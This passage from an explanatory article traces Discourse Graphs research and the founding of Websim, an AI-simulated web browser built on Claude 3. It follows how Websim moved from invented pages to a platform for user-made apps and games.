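Chan continued the work with other people. In a November 2022 message on Synthesis Infrastructures' *Discourse Graphs*, he wrote that moving from personal graphs to communal ones was still a challenge, partly because of the tools. In *Steps Towards an Infrastructure for Scholarly Synthesis*, Chan, Akamatsu and colleagues (2024) described a discourse graph extension for a linked notebook program. They deployed it to the program's users for two and a half years, revised it as people used it, and observed or talked with 48 researchers.

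Several earlier systems for scientists had shut down, so finding researchers who would make these graphs in their everyday work was progress. The study is weaker evidence that the graphs improved the research, because it was designed to develop a tool and learn from its use, and it did not compare similar groups working with and without the tool.

Haisfield was not one of the paper's five authors. Its main example is a graph of evidence on whether banning people from online forums improves behavior, the same subject as a figure in the Scaling Synthesis notebook. Its extension also lets people add structure gradually. Chan worked on both projects, so these similarities show that ideas carried over, but not which ones came from Haisfield.

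The work continued on a small scale. From August 2024 to July 2025, Chan led an $8,550 project on publishing graphs of evidence for public deliberation, according to the University of Maryland's *Open Micropublishing of Evidence Knowledge Graphs for Evidence-Informed Deliberation*. By October 2025, Discourse Graphs, the group developing the tools, listed eight team members, including Chan and the biologist Matthew Akamatsu, but not Haisfield. In 2026, the group's code collection included an Obsidian version, software that gives AI systems access to notes in Roam, and materials from an open-science panel that June. There is no evidence that Haisfield took part in the work after 2022, and by 2024 he was building Websim.

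## How did Websim begin, and what is Haisfield's role in it?

In an April 2024 talk at AGI House, a San Francisco Bay Area meeting place for people who build with AI, Haisfield described how Websim began. He had recently seen a demonstration by Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research. He said it had introduced him to the "sorcery side" of prompt engineering, the craft of wording a request so that a language model does what one wants. Malhotra also introduced him to Sean Lee, who became his co-founder. Latent Space published excerpts from the demonstration and from Haisfield's talk, which it described as the first given on Websim.

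### WorldSim

Malhotra's project, WorldSim, came out at the end of March 2024. In it, a language model simulates a text terminal, a screen where programmers control a computer by typing commands. On a real terminal, the command to list a folder's contents shows the files stored there. WorldSim has no stored files, so the model writes a plausible list. If the user opens one of the invented files, the model writes its contents too.

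In his demonstration, Malhotra guessed that there would be a folder of companies, and the model produced one containing Apple, Google, Anthropic and several others. He later started an imaginary program for simulating worlds, had it create a universe, and asked for Twitter. He hadn't specified when Twitter should appear, so it appeared at the start of the universe, 4.5 billion years before its first tweet. Malhotra warned the audience not to expect the numbers to be right.

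Malhotra used Claude 3, Anthropic's language model at the time. Companies train chat models to reply as a helpful assistant, but he wanted Claude to reply as the terminal. He found Claude easier to move out of the assistant role than OpenAI's GPT-4.

Other people had tried similar things. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had used an early OpenAI model as its game master, and Jonas Degrave of DeepMind got ChatGPT to imitate a whole computer soon after its release. WorldSim influenced Websim directly because Haisfield and Lee both liked it and wondered what the same idea would look like in a web browser.

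### The hackathon

They built the first version at a hackathon, an event where small teams try to get a program working in a day or two. This one was named after Mistral, a French AI company. Latent Space describes Websim as a one-day project "that should have won," so it presumably didn't. Starholder's *20 Minutes into the Future with Websim* (2024), an essay from that month, describes it as an unplanned weekend project. Both could be true if the event lasted a weekend and the pair started late. The first version was small, and people were already making games and art with it before it was a month old.

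Changing from a terminal to a browser probably helped it spread, because few people know terminal commands and nearly everyone can type an address and click a link.

### How the original Websim made a page

An ordinary web address leads to a page somebody has already made, and if nobody has made it, the visitor gets a 404 error. Haisfield told the audience that with Websim, "There's no 404s, everything exists." Websim had no stock of finished pages to search, so any address would work.

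Suppose a visitor types an address for a museum of lost umbrellas. Websim passes the address to Claude 3, which writes the code for a page to fit it, perhaps with opening hours and a link to "Umbrellas left on trains." The model writes the linked page only when the visitor clicks the link. If the visitor fills in a form to report a missing umbrella, Websim intercepts the entry and the model writes the museum's response. In one early demonstration, people "logged in" to an imitation of Elon Musk's email account and read messages the model had generated.

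Two people who typed the same address in their own accounts would get different museums. To show a friend a page, a user had to share a link to that version. The friend could then remix it, which meant asking for changes to get a new version without starting over. Users could also save a page or have the model write it again.

Users could type an ordinary sentence into the address bar instead of a web address. Starholder's essayist pasted in the unfinished essay and got back a page that looked much like the published one. Haisfield still found made-up addresses fun and thought they sometimes made Claude more immersed in the fiction, though he offered no comparison of the two methods.

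The early pages were mostly text and layout. Haisfield and Lee then let them run scripts, the small programs that make a web page respond to its user. After that, one user's video tool requested webcam access, and other users got speech recognition working. Haisfield said users surprised the team "pretty frequently." His own slides were a Websim page with working examples embedded.

### Wikipedia for octopuses

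One of the first pages Haisfield made was a Wikipedia from a universe in which octopuses, and not humans, had become intelligent. He wanted to know what octopus-computer interaction would be like, since an octopus has such different tools from ours for handling a machine. (Human-computer interaction is the field that studies how people use computers.)

He then changed the page by adding parameters to its address. On a normal website, a parameter is a short instruction at the end of an address, such as one that sorts a shop's products by price. It works only if the site's programmers planned for it. Websim's users could invent their own because the model interpreted whatever they typed, and Haisfield said the syntax didn't have to be exact.

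First he asked for a table view, which listed the octopuses' techniques in several columns. Next he added "secrets=revealed." The page's styling changed and new text appeared, sometimes in the same color as the background, so he had to hunt for it. He alternated between the normal and secret pages, following each a little further, and called it "a pretty enjoyable little rabbit hole."

The model made up the secrets when he asked for them, just as it had made up the techniques. This suits the exploratory browsing Haisfield had described years earlier, but it would be a bad way to learn about real octopuses. The same is true of a page he opened during the talk that listed the AI models a company would offer in 2035.

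### From a picture of Figma to a drawing tool

Figma is a program that designers use to draw the screens of apps and websites. Its chief executive, Dylan Field, posted an attempt to open Figma inside Websim. The result looked like a design program but did nothing. Haisfield started a small competition to see who could remix it into something better.

A user named Neil, who had also been helping the team, first had Websim draw rectangles, but they kept disappearing. He then told the model, mostly in ordinary language, to use a canvas (a part of a web page that code can draw on) for the drawing area and to put familiar drawing tools on the left. This produced a Windows 95-style version of Figma. Haisfield drew on it in front of the audience and saved the picture as a file.

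Neil didn't have to write the code, but he needed to know a little about web pages to suggest a canvas, so the example doesn't show that anyone could have done it. He could see what was wrong, ask for a change and look at the result, a feedback loop much like the one Haisfield had worked to shorten in GuidedTrack. The finished tool was a simple drawing program that one person made by improving on another's joke. It was far less capable than Figma, which lets whole teams work on complicated designs.

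### What Haisfield and Joscha Bach thought it was for

Haisfield explained the product mostly in terms of imagination. He had told one user that Websim can make people feel as if they are on drugs, when really they are "playing pretend with the collective creativity and knowledge of the internet." He said some users felt full of energy or even a bit more creative afterward. This is a founder's impression of his keenest users in the first few weeks, and bored users had probably left.

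He also thought Websim gave language models better tools for expression. Chatbots at the time answered mainly in plain text, while a model writing a web page could also use color, layout, movement and buttons. His example was a page of "dynamic typography," with each word in a font chosen to suit its meaning. He then had the page turned into a generator so that anyone could add their own words.

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher then at Liquid AI, attended the same event and made a related point in an interview. He was fascinated that WorldSim and Websim offered environments to explore, whereas a chatbot offers an agent to talk to. A chatbot would have answered a question about octopus computers, but Haisfield got pages with links and could decide where to look next. Bach thought the chatbot format had helped bring AI into everyday work but had also made it hard to get a model to act as anything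 else.

Websim still resembles a chatbot in that the user types a request and waits for a model to respond, and the Starholder essay describes the address bar as a chat interface. The web page format, however, changes what people think of asking for. Few people would keep asking an assistant for secrets about octopuses, but it is natural to keep clicking for more on a page.

Bach also liked a Websim version of a site that shows AI-generated photographs of cats. Claude couldn't produce photographs, so it used simple shapes to draw a cat that was a big square with a face. Bach called this one of the first undeniable cases of AI creativity. That seems generous, since a model that can only draw with shapes has to simplify, though the cat wasn't a copy of the photographs.

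He also noticed a limitation. The model was inventing much of the software's state (the record of what has happened so far) as it went along, and after a big change it might make up something new. This hardly matters in an octopus encyclopedia, but in a shop, the three umbrellas in a customer's basket could become two hats, and a game could lose the player's score.

Bach worried that AI companies would keep their most capable systems for themselves and give the public a "child proof application." Haisfield does not discuss AI risk or alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) in the published excerpts of his talk, and neither Websim's guide nor its South Park Commons page gives his views on them.

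### The move to apps and games

Some people used Websim for practical things early on. Paul Kinlan, who leads Google's work with developers for the Chrome browser, wrote in *I spent an evening on a fictitious web* that he hadn't quite understood the site when he first saw it. He came back a couple of weeks later and made a working tool for comparing time zones, which he needed to arrange a meeting between New York and California. He also made a globe showing the populations of major cities and played some simple games. He compared the site to Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users.

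The product soon became more like that comparison. When Tom's Guide published *Meet Websim*, visitors arrived at a catalog of apps made by other users, with a prompt box at the top. The article is undated, but its writer chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best model available, which suggests it was written in the second half of 2024 or soon after. The writer didn't mention inventing addresses and presented Websim as a way for people to build their app ideas.

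Websim's *The Guide*, in a version from August 2025, describes the later product most fully. Users make "projects" from scratch or from templates, including game templates. Anyone who sends a prompt inside another person's project gets a copy to work on. The original creator can then adopt the copy's changes, with credit to whoever made them. If Neil had improved Field's Figma this way, Field could have added Neil's drawing tools to the first version and credited him.

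Websim also dealt with the forgetting that Bach had noticed. Projects could now have a database, which stores what users enter, and a multiplayer feature for real-time uses such as chat rooms. One of the guide's examples is a generator for "Italian brainrot," an internet joke about absurd creatures with Italian-sounding names. The user types a word or two, a language model generates a name, a picture appears, and a computer voice reads the name aloud. The user can then post the creature to a gallery that others can visit later.

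In the original Websim, the model would have generated a new page at each step. Here, the page stays the same and uses a model only for the parts that need inventing. The result is less surprising than the octopus Wikipedia but much easier to play with other people, because everyone is using the same page.

The models cost money to run, so the company introduced credits and subscriptions. In August 2025, some models were free to use without limit, standard ones cost 100 credits per run, and premium ones also required a paid plan. Users could earn credits by keeping up a daily streak, playing other people's projects, or making a popular project. Subscribers could keep their projects private.

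The later product still made mistakes, and the guide tells users they will run into errors "sooner rather than later." A red triangle marks a problem that Websim may be able to fix, and clicking it sends the model a request to fix it. If the same error keeps coming back, the guide advises returning to a version that worked and trying another prompt or model.

In March 2025, a Hacker News commenter called ClassicRob described helping to make a satirical game on Websim from real government data. The commenter gives no surname, so this may not be Haisfield. The hardest part was working out the game loop, the set of actions a player should want to keep repeating. The commenter thought that most people who make games by prompting an AI end up with "toys and playgrounds." Neil's Figma would be a good example of a toy, though he never meant it to be a game.

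AI models have since become better at this part. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) reported making four games he enjoyed without looking at their code. When he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make one of them a lot more fun, it did. Simon Willison is an experienced programmer, though, and had the skill to tell when a game was dull. If a general-purpose model can now write a good game, Websim has to offer something besides the code, most likely people who will play the game and remix it. Astrocade, a rival built around games that people make with prompts, had 10 million monthly users by October 2026, according to *AI-Generated Games Platform Already Has 10 Million Monthly Users* (Zwiezen, 2026). Websim hosts forums, chat rooms and other small apps as well as games.

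### The founders and Haisfield's current role

Haisfield and Lee discussed the community in their August 2024 Vaporware interview. The episode notes on Chartable, a podcast directory, call it a "social creativity engine," which fits the way users had passed the Figma page from person to person. The notes also list Bret Victor's influence on creative coding as a topic and mention that Lee came to Google from the live coding community, whose members write programs as a performance, often to make music or images.

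The notes don't explain how the two divided the work. Lee had built prototyping tools at Google, so he may have done more of the engineering while Haisfield focused on design and users. At AGI House, Haisfield acted as a host as well as a speaker. He collected other people's creations for his slides, credited them by name, and invited the audience to make something that night and share the links. But he also made many pages himself, and two-person companies rarely divide roles strictly.

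South Park Commons also lists a third founder, Max Bittker. The accounts from April 2024 name only Haisfield and Lee, so Bittker probably joined after the hackathon. His experience suited the later product. On his website, he lists about a year as a product designer at Castle, an app for making and sharing games, and three years of teaching the design of creative tools at New York University. He also made Sandspiel, a drawing game in which users play with simulated particles such as sand. It has an attached social network, and people have uploaded more than 800,000 pictures.

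The South Park Commons page, which was online in April 2026, is the latest good source for who founded the company and for Haisfield's title, "cofounder." It doesn't give him a narrower job, such as head of design. It describes Bittker as working at Websim now, while Lee's entry leaves out Websim and mentions an interest in real-time video generation. Lee may have moved on to other projects or written the entry before Websim existed. The August 2025 guide is the latest detailed source on the product. No company statement from 2026 seems to be available, so it isn't clear how active Websim still is or how much time Haisfield spends on it.
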